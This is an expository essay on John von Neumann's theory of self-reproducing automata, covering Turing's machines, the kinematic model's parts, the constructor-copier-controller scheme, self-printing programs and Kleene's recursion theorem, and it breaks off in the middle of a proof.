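# Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine: heritable descriptions, material construction, and the safety of systems that copy themselves

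## The puzzle von Neumann set out to solve

A self-reproducing machine makes another machine like itself, with the same ability to make more. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to design some of the first electronic computers, developed the first rigorous theory of such machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He worked on paper and treated self-reproduction as a problem of logic and organisation. He asked whether a machine built from lifeless parts could reproduce as living cells do, and how its parts would have to work together. The same questions now come up for factories that might make their own equipment, and for AI programs that can copy themselves from one computer to another.

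Von Neumann's general word for a machine was *automaton*. An automaton is a machine, real or defined only on paper, whose behaviour follows from its state and inputs by fixed rules. A computer is an automaton, and von Neumann counted the human nervous system as another. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he treated the elements of an automaton as "black boxes", specifying how each one responds to each stimulus but leaving open what goes on inside it.

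### Turing's machine and its tape

The theory starts from the work of the English logician Alan Turing. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he wanted to define precisely what anyone can calculate by following rules. He compared a person computing a number to a simple machine with a finite number of states. A tape divided into squares runs through it, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine its next step, in which it can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. The tape never runs out, so a calculation cannot fail merely for lack of room.

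A machine that adds two whole numbers needs only four working states. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* writes a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so that 2 is 111 and 1 is 11, with a single 0 between the two numbers. Blank squares count as 0. The machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost one and obeys this table:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
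|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep the 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 2 and 1, the machine starts with 111011 on its tape. It erases the first 1, then moves right until it reaches the 0 in the middle and changes it to a 1, which leaves 011111. It then returns to the left end, erases another 1 and stops. The four remaining 1s stand for 3. The same table can add any other pair of numbers because it is part of the machine, while the numbers are on the tape.

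The table is itself only a set of marks, though, so it can be written on a tape too. In Turing's code for doing this, each state becomes a D followed by as many As as the number of the state, a blank becomes D, the symbol 0 becomes DC, a move to the right becomes R, and a semicolon ends the rule. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes `DADDCRDAA;`, or 3133253117 once digits replace the characters. Turing's first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, has four rules, which make a number of 47 digits. That number fully determines the machine. It is a simple example of a *description*, a string of marks that specifies a machine.

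Turing then designed one fixed machine, the *universal machine*, that can compute whatever any other machine computes, provided that its tape holds the other machine's description. One region of the tape holds this description, and the other holds a running record of the imitated machine's tape, the square it is scanning and its current state. The universal machine takes the latest state and scanned symbol from the record and compares them with the start of each rule in the description until it finds a match. It then writes a new record with the change that the rule specifies, and repeats the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the whole procedure consists of finding, comparing, marking and copying strings of symbols.

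Such a machine has a fixed size, yet it can match machines twice as large because the extra size goes into the description. Von Neumann thought this ability no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar and follow their instructions.

### Two arguments about complication

Von Neumann was interested in a quantity he called *complication*, which he acknowledged had no exact definition. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published after his death, von Neumann (1966) described it as "the potentiality to do things", meaning how involved an object's operations are rather than how involved the object looks. When he needed a number, he used the crudest measure, a count of elementary parts. By that measure, the computers of 1948 had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements, compared with about ten billion nerve cells in the human nervous system.

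Two ideas about complication seemed obvious to von Neumann, but they contradict each other. The first comes from machines, since a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces people make with it. More generally, if automaton A is to make automaton B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B, along with equipment to interpret the description and carry out the work. Complication should therefore drop at every step from maker to product.

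The argument is easier to test when one writes it as an inequality, which von Neumann did not do. Let K stand for complication:

K(maker) ≥ K(description of the product) + K(equipment that uses the description)

Suppose that a full description is at least as complicated as the thing it describes, and that the maker's equipment adds some complexity of its own. Then K(maker) is greater than K(product). If the product is a copy of the maker, K(maker) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible, so no machine could make its equal. This conclusion depends on both suppositions and on counting the description as part of the maker.

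The opposing argument is that organisms routinely produce other organisms with no loss of complication. Von Neumann remarked that by any reasonable theory of probability an organism is an extremely unlikely arrangement of parts, and that only reproduction makes the abundance of organisms less of a miracle, because once one exists, many will follow. Over long periods complication has even increased, since today's organisms descend from far simpler ones. He found it inconceivable that those ancestors held any description of what would come after them.

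Von Neumann considered one way to reduce the conflict, but he saw that it does not help with evolution. A gene acts only inside another organism, so perhaps it need not hold a complete description of the offspring, only "a few cues for a few alternatives", and the surrounding organism would supply the rest. That may be fair for a child that grows inside a parent, but evolution began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings, with no more complicated organism to supply the rest.

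How much a description must contain is also less clear than the argument from machines suggests. Von Neumann's example was how people recognise triangles. They see one in a figure with curved sides, in one with gaps, in three dots or in a patch of shading, and a full account of what they accept grows longer with every case. He suspected that the shortest description of what the visual part of the brain does might be its own wiring diagram. He thought that a simple automaton's behaviour takes less space to describe than the automaton itself, but that the reverse is true of very complicated ones. He attributed this to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel.

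Arthur Burks, the philosopher and computer pioneer who edited the lectures, could not work out which theorem von Neumann meant, so he wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel offered a guess, but added that the theorem implied nothing about the number of symbols needed. He thought the universal machine was a better illustration. Turing had shown that no general procedure can predict what such a machine will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to be an endless list of cases.

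This exchange concerns descriptions of what a machine *does*. To build a machine, a maker needs only a description of how it fits together, and a finite list of parts and connections (or of building steps) is enough. The possibility that a description of behaviour might grow without limit is therefore no extra obstacle to self-reproduction. However, a maker can follow a correct building description and still produce a machine whose behaviour nobody has a general method of predicting.

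Too little was known in the 1940s about how organisms work for von Neumann to expect biology to settle the conflict. He proposed instead to study automata that people understand completely because they made them, or at least defined them on paper. One self-reproducing machine defined on paper would be enough to show that complication need not always fall, even if it falls in every machine below some minimum size.

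### A machine whose output is other machines

Turing's universal machine already did part of what von Neumann needed, since it took a description of another machine and acted on it. Von Neumann found the scheme "too narrow in one respect only". A Turing machine's output is a marked tape, and he wanted an automaton whose output is another automaton. The computers of the day had the same limitation, since they took in punched cards or magnetic tape and changed the marks on them.

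That change also requires describing the machine in terms of its parts. Turing defined his machine as a whole, by its states and rules, without saying what it was made of, so a builder would have nothing to assemble. Von Neumann found a model for starting from the parts in the work of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In 1943 they had described idealised nerve cells that either fire or do not fire, and had shown that networks of these cells can carry out any behaviour that can be specified completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. But these networks output pulses, not nerve cells, so they did not produce anything like themselves either.

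Von Neumann's scheme combines the two approaches. He lists about a dozen kinds of elementary parts and imagines a large supply of them floating around the automaton, which builds only by picking them up and joining them together. Even the counterpart of Turing's tape has to consist of these parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that the input and output are therefore made of the same material as the machine itself. The puzzle then becomes whether there is an arrangement of these parts that, when someone places it among the loose supply, will build other arrangements exactly like itself.

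In a manuscript that he began in 1952, von Neumann broke the subject into five questions:

- When can automata carry out every logical operation that finite means allow?
- Can one automaton build another from raw materials?
- Can a single automaton build every other automaton, given suitable instructions?
- Can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and perform further tasks as well?
- Can building of this kind lead from simpler automata to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient?

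Turing had answered the question about logic. Von Neumann expected to answer the three about construction and self-reproduction, but he thought the one about evolution first had to be stated more clearly, especially what "efficient" means.

### The lectures, the manuscripts and the book

It is uncertain why von Neumann chose self-reproduction. Ferrarini (2025), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton*, describes a 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in which von Neumann judged the human nervous system too hard a place to begin and suggested the bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. *From Idea to Reality* presents self-reproduction and evolution as his way to get machines complicated enough to solve practical problems. The page it cites from the 1966 book lists the five questions but gives no motive. Ferrarini thinks the topic took him away from his engineering goals.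 Burks, who had worked with von Neumann on early computers, wrote that he did not know the reason, though he found it plausible that the problem grew out of that work.

In June 1948 von Neumann gave three lectures to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, probably to prepare for a public talk. He gave that talk on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour at the California Institute of Technology, and it appeared in print in 1951. He gave five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He started the long manuscript in the autumn of 1952, worked on it for about a year, and presented some of its ideas in the Vanuxem Lectures at Princeton University in March 1953.

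Von Neumann never finished the manuscript. In a March 1955 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, von Neumann (1955) called his work on self-reproduction "very incomplete" and said he was writing it up in detail. Burks found little or no sign of work on the manuscript after 1953. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and the University of Illinois Press published the book in 1966, with the Illinois lectures as the first part and the manuscript as the second. Burks corrected the manuscript's errors and added a closing chapter that shows how to complete the design.

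These papers vary in how reliably they preserve von Neumann's wording. The recording of the Illinois lectures is lost, and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages, which Burks repaired using two sets of listeners' notes. For the June 1948 lectures, he had only the notes and memories of people who attended. The Hixon paper, a sketch, is the only account of the early design that von Neumann published himself.

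Burks counted five models of self-reproduction that von Neumann considered. In the kinematic model, which came first, a machine moves and joins solid parts. In the cellular model, which von Neumann took furthest, the machine is a pattern on a grid. The "excitation-threshold-fatigue" model is made of nerve-like elements that need time to recover after firing. The continuous model uses differential equations like those for diffusion, and the probabilistic model includes chance.

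## The kinematic machine: its parts, its surroundings and how it builds

The kinematic model is the easiest of von Neumann's five models to picture, since it is a machine that floats among loose parts and joins them together. Burks chose the name because the model deals with movement, position and contact but ignores force and energy.

The most detailed account Burks knew of the parts came from von Neumann's June 1948 lectures. Burks printed his reconstruction of it in his edition of von Neumann's Illinois lectures. He suspected that von Neumann had not yet settled on a final list.

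### Eight kinds of part

Four of the parts handle signals, and the other four give the machine a body that can move and change. Time advances in equal steps, and a part takes one step to respond to a signal. Von Neumann called most of the parts "organs".

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stimulus organ | Sends a signal if one arrives at either input (*p* or *q*) |
| Coincidence organ | Sends a signal only if signals arrive at both inputs (*p* and *q*) |
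| Inhibitory organ | Sends a signal if one arrives at input *p* and none at input *q* (*p* and not *q*) |
| Stimuli producer | Acts as a source of signals |
| Rigid member, or girder | Forms the frame and carries no signals |
| Fusing organ | On a signal, welds together two points that it touches |
| Cutting organ | On a signal, undoes a weld |
| Muscle | On a signal, shrinks to zero length without losing its connections, and stays that way until the signals stop |

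The machine needs a stimuli producer because the other signal parts do nothing until a signal reaches them. A control circuit must also be able to send a signal when nothing arrives. A designer can achieve this by connecting a stimuli producer to input *p* of an inhibitory organ, which then sends a signal at every step except when a signal arrives at *q*.

Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that von Neumann wanted such passive parts because a half-built machine that was already active could interfere with its own construction, or even prevent anyone from finishing it. The stimuli producer is an exception, so a builder would presumably have to connect it late.

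The number of parts varies between accounts. Von Neumann gave about a dozen in his public lecture of 1948, and 10, 12 or 15 in Illinois the following year, including some that supply energy. Burks's 1969 version has nine, because he separates switching from delay and adds a part that identifies other parts.

### The reservoir and the catching of parts

Burks pictures the supply of loose parts, or reservoir, as an infinite lake on which the parts drift at random. The drifting serves only to bring every kind of part within the machine's reach. He points out that the parts could just as well be laid out in order, with the machine going to the ones it needs. The mathematician Edward Moore (1956) used a setting of this sort in a popular account, placing the machine in a stock room full of wires, relays and batteries, where it and its offspring keep making duplicates until the stock runs out.

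Von Neumann's machine relies on drifting parts, so it has to identify each one it catches. Two stimulus units stick out of its body, and it tests any part that touches them. If it sends a signal into the part, a stimulus organ will pass the signal on, a girder will not, and a muscle will contract.

The 1948 lectures included only a few remarks of this kind, but the method would work for other parts too. Suppose the machine can reach both inputs of an unknown signal part. A stimulus organ responds to a signal at either input, and a coincidence organ responds only when both inputs receive signals. An inhibitory organ responds to a signal at one particular input unless the other input also receives one. Fusing and cutting organs are harder to recognise because they have no visible effect unless they are touching something to weld or cut. The machine would need to keep some test pieces for them.

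According to the nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), if the machine picks up a part other than the one the tape specifies, it throws it back and takes another until it finds the right one. This would be slow, because if the eight kinds of part were equally common, the machine would need an average of eight catches for each part it used. Freitas and Merkle cite an estimate that the machine might have hundreds of thousands or millions of parts, so building one copy could take millions of catches.

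After identifying a part, the machine must still find the part's ends and the point to weld. Burks thought this information could come from sensing abilities built into the muscles, fusing organs and cutting organs, or from separate sensors working in step with them. Either design would need exact rules for how each part behaves when it meets another, and he thought it difficult to find a set that was both complete and simple. In *Parts closure in a kinematic self-replicating programmable constructor*, Stevens treats a closely related task as an open problem: designing a physical machine that is made of a few kinds of simple part and can build other objects as well as copies of itself from scattered parts of those kinds.

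### Making one joint

The smallest job in construction is joining point *a* on one girder to point *b* on another, and it shows how the parts work together. Burks worked out how von Neumann presumably meant this to happen. Muscle 1 stretches between *a* and *b*, and muscle 2 between *a* and *c*, the working end of a fusing organ.

1. At time *t*, signals reach both muscles.
2. By time *t* + 1, both muscles have shrunk to zero length, which brings *a*, *b* and *c* together at one point. The signals to the muscles continue, and a signal now reaches the fusing organ.
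3. By time *t* + 2, the fusing organ has welded *a* to *b*. The signals to the muscles stop.
4. The muscles return to their original length. Muscle 2 moves the fusing organ away from the joint, and muscle 1 comes loose at one end or both.

In the last step, a muscle at full length cannot still have one end on each of points *a* and *b*, because they are now the same point. The muscle has to detach at one end or the other, but the only one of the eight parts that detaches things is the cutting organ, which would need a muscle of its own to bring it into place. The start has a similar problem, because something must already have attached the muscles to the girders and the fusing organ. As far as Burks could tell, von Neumann never discussed how muscles gain and lose their connections.

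The gap looks repairable. If the machine kept a permanent set of muscles and fusing organs as a kind of hand, it would only have to grip and release new parts, not weld its tools to each one. Burks's 1969 list partly allows this, since his moving part can be an artificial hand, but a hand that can grip is a more capable part than a rod that shrinks.

### A tape made of girders

Even the tape that holds the description has to consist of the machine's own kinds of part, so von Neumann made it out of girders. A row of them, welded end to end in a zigzag, forms the backbone, and each joint in the backbone holds one binary digit. An extra girder sticking out from the joint means 1, and the absence of one means 0. With the zigzag drawn straight, the string 1101 looks like this:

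```
     |     |           |
  ---o-----o-----o-----o---
     1     1     0     1
```

This tape takes eight girders, five in the backbone and three at the sides. To change the string to 1001, the machine uses its muscles to move along the tape to the second joint, where a cutting organ separates the side girder from the backbone:

```
     |                 |
  ---o-----o-----o-----o---
     1     0     0     1
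```

Changing the digit back takes more work. The machine has to sense a girder among the floating parts, pick it up, hold it against the joint and weld it on. It lengthens the tape in the same way. Writing a 1 therefore uses up a part, while erasing it returns a part to the reservoir.

Even a short description needs many girders. The number that describes Turing's machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately has 47 digits, all between 1 and 7. If each digit were written as three binary digits, the tape would have 141 joints and 142 girders in its backbone, plus a side girder for every 1. Von Neumann used binary only to keep the notation small, and he said that more elaborate side chains could stand for more symbols. He suspected that writing codes in a straight line was "chiefly a literary habit", and that a very efficient language would probably not be linear.

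Von Neumann thought that exact definitions of his dozen or so parts would fit on two printed pages and would provide a formal language for describing any machine made from them. At first, he preferred to have the tape list the building steps in order. In Burks's 1969 account, the tape lists the parts and their connections instead. This gives the builder more to do, because it must also find an order in which it can put the parts together. Otherwise, it could close up a frame before filling the inside.

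### How large a part should be

Whether any of this explains self-reproduction depends on what counts as a part. If the parts were comparable to whole living organisms, von Neumann said, "you obviously have killed the problem", because the parts would already have the abilities the theory was supposed to explain. But if the parts could be no larger than a molecule or an atom, the theory would get stuck on questions about the structure of matter and the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds. He considered those questions important, but they come before his own question about organisation.

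Von Neumann compared the choice of parts with choosing axioms in geometry. A geometer does not take advanced theorems as axioms, and does not start by constructing numbers from sets. Von Neumann knew of no strict rule for choosing between these extremes. In the 1948 lecture he pointed out that a designer could reduce the list to a single part by giving it every function. His compromise was to give no part a function that was too complicated, or several functions that were obviously separate.

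Someone objected to von Neumann that a complicated enough part would make self-reproduction trivial. Arbib (1966), in *Simple Self-Reproducing Universal Automata*, quotes the objection from notes that Burks wrote in 1960, and replies that the parts need not be especially simple. In his view, the result is worth having if parts at one level of complexity can form self-reproducing wholes at any higher level. The eight parts seem reasonable by this standard, since passing on a signal, shrinking or making a weld is much simpler than building a machine.

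Arbib's own design also shows what a designer gains by using more capable parts, which in this grid model are cells. Each cell in von Neumann's grid has only 29 possible states, and the machine is extremely complicated to program and takes a great many steps to do anything. Each of Arbib's cells can run a program of up to 20 instructions. This makes the whole machine far easier to program and much faster, but it moves some of the complexity from the arrangement of the cells into the cells themselves. Arbib also brought back the welding from the 1948 lectures, so that groups of cells could move together.

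### The half of the problem that von Neumann set aside

Energy is the most obvious omission. In the 1948 version, muscles shrink and fusing organs weld without a power source. Von Neumann meant to deal with this later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. The model also leaves out forces, so a muscle moves a large frame as easily as a single girder. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the machine cannot maintain itself and that damage from outside could easily disable it. There was never a complete design, which Freitas and Merkle attribute partly to von Neumann's early death.

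Von Neumann was most concerned about the parts. He told his Illinois audience that by simply assuming them he had thrown out half of the problem, and "it may be the more important half". He had given up explaining how real atoms and molecules could make up a muscle or a nerve cell, and had set aside what he called the most intriguing question of why the working parts of organisms are the kinds of things they are. These parts range from a few microns to a few decimetres across. He found this a very peculiar range for something elementary, because even the smallest are at least a hundred thousand times the size of truly elementary particles of matter.

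In 1955 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised a related doubt in a draft paper. He wrote that von Neumann's model relied on a supply of organised parts, and that the information already in them "perhaps begs the question of biological reproduction". Von Neumann (1955) disagreed, and sent him a short proof. He had shown that, in given surroundings M, for any machine A there is another machine, A′, that will reproduce itself and also produce A when placed in M. Since M is the same whatever A is, M cannot contain the information that specifies A, so that information must be in A′.

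Lederberg (1955) answered that he had meant the material. He suspected that any working model someone could actually build would have considerable information in its available parts, whatever was logically possible. He added that the self-sufficiency of organisms is limited too. By September, after seeing a revised draft, von Neumann (1955) agreed with Lederberg and thought they had been discussing different things.

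Von Neumann's proof concerns the information that distinguishes one product from another. The reservoir of girders and muscles is the same whether the machine in it is building a clock or a copy of itself, so the difference must come from the description. The proof does not cover what all the products have in common, such as a fusing organ's ability to make a sound weld every time. The parts have that ability from the start, so the description does not need to specify it.

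Freitas and Merkle also note that the machine's surroundings supply it with fairly sophisticated parts, and they compare it to a living cell in a bath of oxygen, glucose and other nutrients. The comparison is fair in that neither makes everything it needs, but a cell builds its own working parts from small molecules, while von Neumann's machine finds its muscles ready-made.

### Whether the motion is worth having

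Burks thought that the moving parts complicated the model without making it more informative. He argued that their motion is too far from real physics and chemistry to be interesting in itself, and too far from logic and control to help explain those. He concluded that the complications it brings "are not worth their cost".

Von Neumann had come to a similar view by 1952. He wrote that even without forces or energy, the model requires complicated reasoning about geometry and motion, which a first attempt should avoid as far as possible. He planned to bring back geometry, motion, mechanics, physics and chemistry later, in roughly that order. An example of the difficulty is the open question of whether the kinematic machine needs three dimensions, which he raised in 1948. He suspected that a flat surface would not be enough unless it had several connected layers. Burks later thought that two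 dimensions would probably be enough, but his evidence came from the grid model, where von Neumann's design fits in a plane.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested the grid to von Neumann while they were discussing the kinematic model. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a further reason for the change: the kinematic version was hard to treat rigorously, so it might not have convinced a determined sceptic. Nothing moves on a grid, and the machine instead sends signals to distant cells to change their states. Burks observed that this reverses the relation between moving and reproducing. A kinematic machine reproduces by moving parts, whereas a pattern on a grid "moves" only when a machine copies it to a new place and destroys the original.

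Burks's judgement is sound for the study of logic and automata, which was his purpose, but it is less convincing for anyone who wants to know what problems a physical self-reproducing machine would face. William Stevens has simulated such machines at the Open University in Britain. In *A self-replicating programmable constructor in a kinematic simulation environment* (2011), he argues that grid models can represent how such a machine processes information, but that they do not represent material parts and are poor at representing anything that depends on how components move and connect. *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*, which describes a simulation called JohnnyVon, likewise holds that work towards physical machines must at some point abandon the grid. JohnnyVon's automata drift through a continuous two-dimensional space with simulated viscosity, attraction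 and repulsion.

The biggest difference is that solid parts can run out. In the three-dimensional simulation in Stevens's *A kinematic model of a self-replicating programmable constructing machine*, the rules let parts move, connect and disconnect but keep the total amount of matter constant. On von Neumann's grid, by contrast, a machine makes a new component by changing the state of a blank cell, which uses up only space.

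The supply of loose parts limits how many offspring kinematic machines can build. If the reservoir holds *s* parts of some kind, and each new machine, with its tape, needs *n* of them, the loose parts can supply at most *s*/*n* offspring. The kind of part with the smallest ratio sets the limit for the whole population. With 10,000 muscles in the reservoir and 100 in each machine, there can be no more than 100 offspring, however many girders are left over. Von Neumann avoided this limit by assuming a practically unlimited supply.

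If the supply did run low, the machines themselves would be the largest remaining stock of parts. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann's automaton can put parts together and take apart any assembled objects it finds, and he does not exempt other machines.

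## One description used twice: the constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann's solution works with any parts that can form both machines and written descriptions, not just girders and muscles. It divides the work of reproduction among three machines, each with a simple job.

### Three machines that cannot reproduce alone

The *constructor*, A, takes a description φ(X) and builds the machine X from loose parts. Like Turing's universal machine, it is not limited to machines of its own size. The *copier*, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. In 1948 von Neumann compared B to a machine that reads a punched tape and punches a copy. The *controller*, C, starts A and B in the right order, attaches the new description to the new machine and releases the pair.

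Von Neumann changed some of his letters between 1948 and 1949, and the letter D has a different meaning in each year:

| Meaning | 1949 lectures | 1948 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor, copier, controller | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The three together | A + B + C | D |
| Description of a machine X | φ(X) | I with subscript X, an "instruction" |
| The three with their own description | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) | E |
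| Payload, meaning any extra machine | D | F |

The argument is easier to follow in the 1949 letters. A plus sign means only that the objects are present together.

None of the three machines can reproduce itself. If someone gives A its own description, φ(A), it will build a second A, but the new A has no description to work from and so cannot build anything. B can turn one description into two but never produces a machine. C, on its own, has nothing to control. A helper could keep the As reproducing by copying φ(A) and giving a copy to each new A, but the helper would then be doing the work of B and C. Von Neumann concluded that a self-reproducing system can consist entirely of parts that do not reproduce themselves.

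### One full cycle, in two orders

To make the three machines reproduce, von Neumann gave them the description of all three together. The starting point is therefore (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

In the 1948 version, building comes first:

1. C starts A, which reads φ(A + B + C) and builds a new A + B + C.
2. C starts B, which makes a second φ(A + B + C).
3. C inserts the second description into the new machine and releases it.

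In the Illinois lectures of 1949, copying comes first, and the machine uses up descriptions as it reads them:

1. C starts B, which consumes φ(A + B + C) and makes two copies of it.
2. C starts A, which builds a new A + B + C and destroys one of the copies as it goes.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts them loose.

Both versions produce a complete offspring, but they leave the parent in different conditions.

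| Stage | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 machine, 1 description | 1 machine, 1 description |
| After one operation | 2 machines, 1 description | 1 machine, 2 descriptions |
| After both operations | 2 machines, 2 descriptions | 2 machines, 1 description |
| After release | Parent and offspring both have a description | Only the offspring has one |

The 1949 parent is intact but can do nothing more, because its only description has gone to the offspring. Burks pointed this out in his edition of von Neumann's lectures and proposed that B make three copies as a remedy. A uses up one, another goes to the offspring, and the parent keeps the last.

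The difference affects how a population grows. If every machine repeats the 1948 cycle and the parts don't run out, there will be 2ᵏ complete machines after *k* rounds. The 1949 cycle, followed exactly, leaves one complete machine and *k* machines without descriptions. If reading destroys a description, copying also has to come before construction, because otherwise A would destroy the only description before B could copy it.

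In his manuscript on the grid model, von Neumann returned to building the offspring before copying the description. The parent finishes by sending the offspring a signal that starts it. The parent can then stop for good or begin again, but if it begins again it must build in a different place, or it will try to put the second offspring on top of the first.

### How copying stops the regress

A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems impossible, because the plan would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

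In von Neumann's code for the grid, the description of a rectangle of cells is too long to fit inside that rectangle. To describe a rectangle of N cells, he lists six numbers for its size and position and one for the state of each cell, with commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end. Even if every number fits into a single cell, the description takes up N + 6 cells for numbers, N + 5 for commas and 1 for the full stop, or 2N + 12 in all. A 10,000-cell rectangle therefore needs a description of at least 20,012 cells.

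He solves this by leaving the description out of what it describes. φ(A + B + C) specifies only the three machines. Every machine that A builds in this scheme has a place for a description, and φ(A + B + C) specifies that place but not which description will go there. B copies the parent's description for the offspring. It can copy a description of any length because it repeats the same operation on one mark after another.

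The machine therefore uses the same marks in two ways. A treats them as commands, with different marks leading to different building steps, while B treats them as data and only has to copy each one. Freitas and Merkle call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. Without B, A would have to build the new description too, so φ would need to contain a description of itself, and the regress would return.

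The double use also answers the argument that, as a rule, a maker must be more complicated than its product. That argument depends on counting the description as part of the maker but not of the product, and here the offspring has a description too. In the example above, the parent and its description together occupy at least 30,012 cells, and the offspring and its description occupy exactly the same number. Von Neumann stressed that neither A nor B alone breaks the old rule, because A produces X only from a description at least as complex as X, and two copies of a description are of no higher order than one.

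### Whether the argument is circular

There is an obvious objection. Von Neumann explains what C does by referring to a machine X, and then chooses an X that contains C. He seems to need the finished machine in order to define one of its parts. His reply in the Illinois lectures was that the order of the definitions prevents this:

1. A can build any machine X in a given class when it has φ(X).
2. B can copy any description.
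3. C runs A and B on φ(X) and joins the results, and its design is the same for every X.
4. Premises 1 to 3 fully specify A, B and C, so A + B + C is a definite machine with a definite description.
5. A + B + C belongs to the class of machines that A can build.
6. A + B + C can therefore take the place of X.

In premises 1 to 3, the designer does not need to know which X will come later, just as the designer of a photocopier does not need to know that someone will copy its manual. In 1948 von Neumann made a similar point about the order of events. The new A + B + C already exists when B has to copy the description, and adding a description does not alter it.

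The logic is sound, but premise 5 needs separate proof. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, observes that it is "by no means trivial". Suppose that A could place parts only in a single flat layer, but A itself needed two layers. A might be able to build every flat machine and still be unable to build A + B + C. Calling A "universal" does not prove that it can build A + B + C, because a constructor is universal only for a particular class of products. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar warning from the artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin, who thinks von Neumann obscured the problem on the grid by considering only machines that are inactive when first built. McMullin adds that reproduction requires far less than universality, since A only has to be able to build A + B + C.

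A designer can establish premise 5 by producing a complete design and checking it. Norton (2026) does this in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, for networks of on-off units like the idealised nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts. One fixed network runs other networks, which it stores as lists of records in a ring of memory banks. A stored constructor of 143 records reads a description twice, in the 1948 order. On one reading it builds the described network in the next bank, and on the other it copies the description onto the next tape. It then passes control to the network it has built. When the description is its own, the constructor is reproduced exactly in every generation until every bank holds a copy. Norton proved this in Rocq, a system that checks each step of a proof by computer.

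The fixed network underneath plays the same role as the unchanging rule on von Neumann's grid, and it does not reproduce. Norton's proof therefore shows that a stored machine can rebuild itself inside a working host, but not that it can build the host.

### Adding a payload

Since X can be any machine that A is able to build, it can also be A + B + C together with something else. Von Neumann called the addition D, and it can be any machine in the class, whether or not it has anything to do with reproduction. The first machine, or founder, then differs from its offspring:

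| | Machine | Description it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A + B + C | φ(A + B + C + D) |
| Offspring | A + B + C + D | φ(A + B + C + D) |

The founder has a description that includes a payload, but it doesn't have the payload itself. Its offspring and every later generation have both. The three original machines need no redesign, because A builds D as it builds everything else in the description, and B copies the longer description as it would a shorter one.

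In the 1948 lecture and the later manuscript, the extra machine is a separate by-product. The parent builds a new A + B + C, gives it the full description, and also builds the by-product. Von Neumann compared this with genes, which he thought typically reproduce themselves and also cause particular enzymes to be produced. Freitas and Merkle hold that a payload turns the reproducing machine into a general-purpose manufacturing system.

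Each new machine needs the parts for the payload, D, and a description long enough to specify D. In von Neumann's grid code, each cell of the payload adds at least two cells to the description. But reproduction does not depend on D, so a random change in D's part of the description can pass to the offspring without preventing further reproduction.

### The same pattern in a program

Programmers face a small version of the same problem when they try to write a program that prints its own text. An obvious attempt, a print command followed by the program's text in quotation marks, fails because that text includes the quotation, so the quotation has to contain another quotation, and so on without end.

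Storing a description and using it twice solves the problem here too. This program in the language Python prints itself exactly:

```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

The top line stores text under the name *t*. The text describes the bottom line and contains nothing about the top line. The bottom line uses *t* twice. The command `print("t =", repr(t))` does the copier's job by printing the text with its name and quotation marks, which reproduces the top line. The command `print(t)` does the constructor's job by printing the text without quotation marks, which produces the bottom line. Here the constructor's job is only to remove the quotation marks.

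Programmers call such programs *quines*. Sayama describes the technique as exactly the one von Neumann proposed.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that the trick is not peculiar to Python. Number all the programs in some programming language, and write run(*n*, *x*) for the output of program *n* on input *x*. Let *h* be any computable rule that turns every program number into another. Kleene's *recursion theorem* states that there is always a program *n* whose behaviour the rule leaves unchanged:

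run(*h*(*n*), *x*) = run(*n*, *x*) for every input *x*

If one side never produces an output, neither does the other. The theorem concerns only what the two programs do, so their texts may differ. Textbooks usually write it as φ_{h(n)} = φ_n, where φ_n is the function that program *n* computes. This φ is unrelated to von Neumann's descriptions.

To get a self-printing program, let *h*(*y*) be the number of a program that prints *y* whatever its input. By the theorem, some program *n* does the same as program *h*(*n*), which prints *n*. So program *n* prints its own number, which fully determines its text. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* presents this as the theorem's application to von Neumann's machines.

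The proof also uses one thing twice:

1. For any program number *m*, let *s*(*m*) be the number of a program that works out run(*m*, *m*), applies *h* to the result, and runs the program with the number it gets.
2. A computer can work out *s*(*m*) from *m*, so some program does this. Call its number *t*. Then run(*t*, *m*) = *s*(*m*).
3. Let *n* be *s*(*t*). By step 2, run(*t*, *t*) is also *n*.
4. By step 1, program *n* works out run(*t*, *t*), which is *n*, applies *h* and runs program *h*(*n*). Programs *n* and *h*(*n*) therefore do the same thing.

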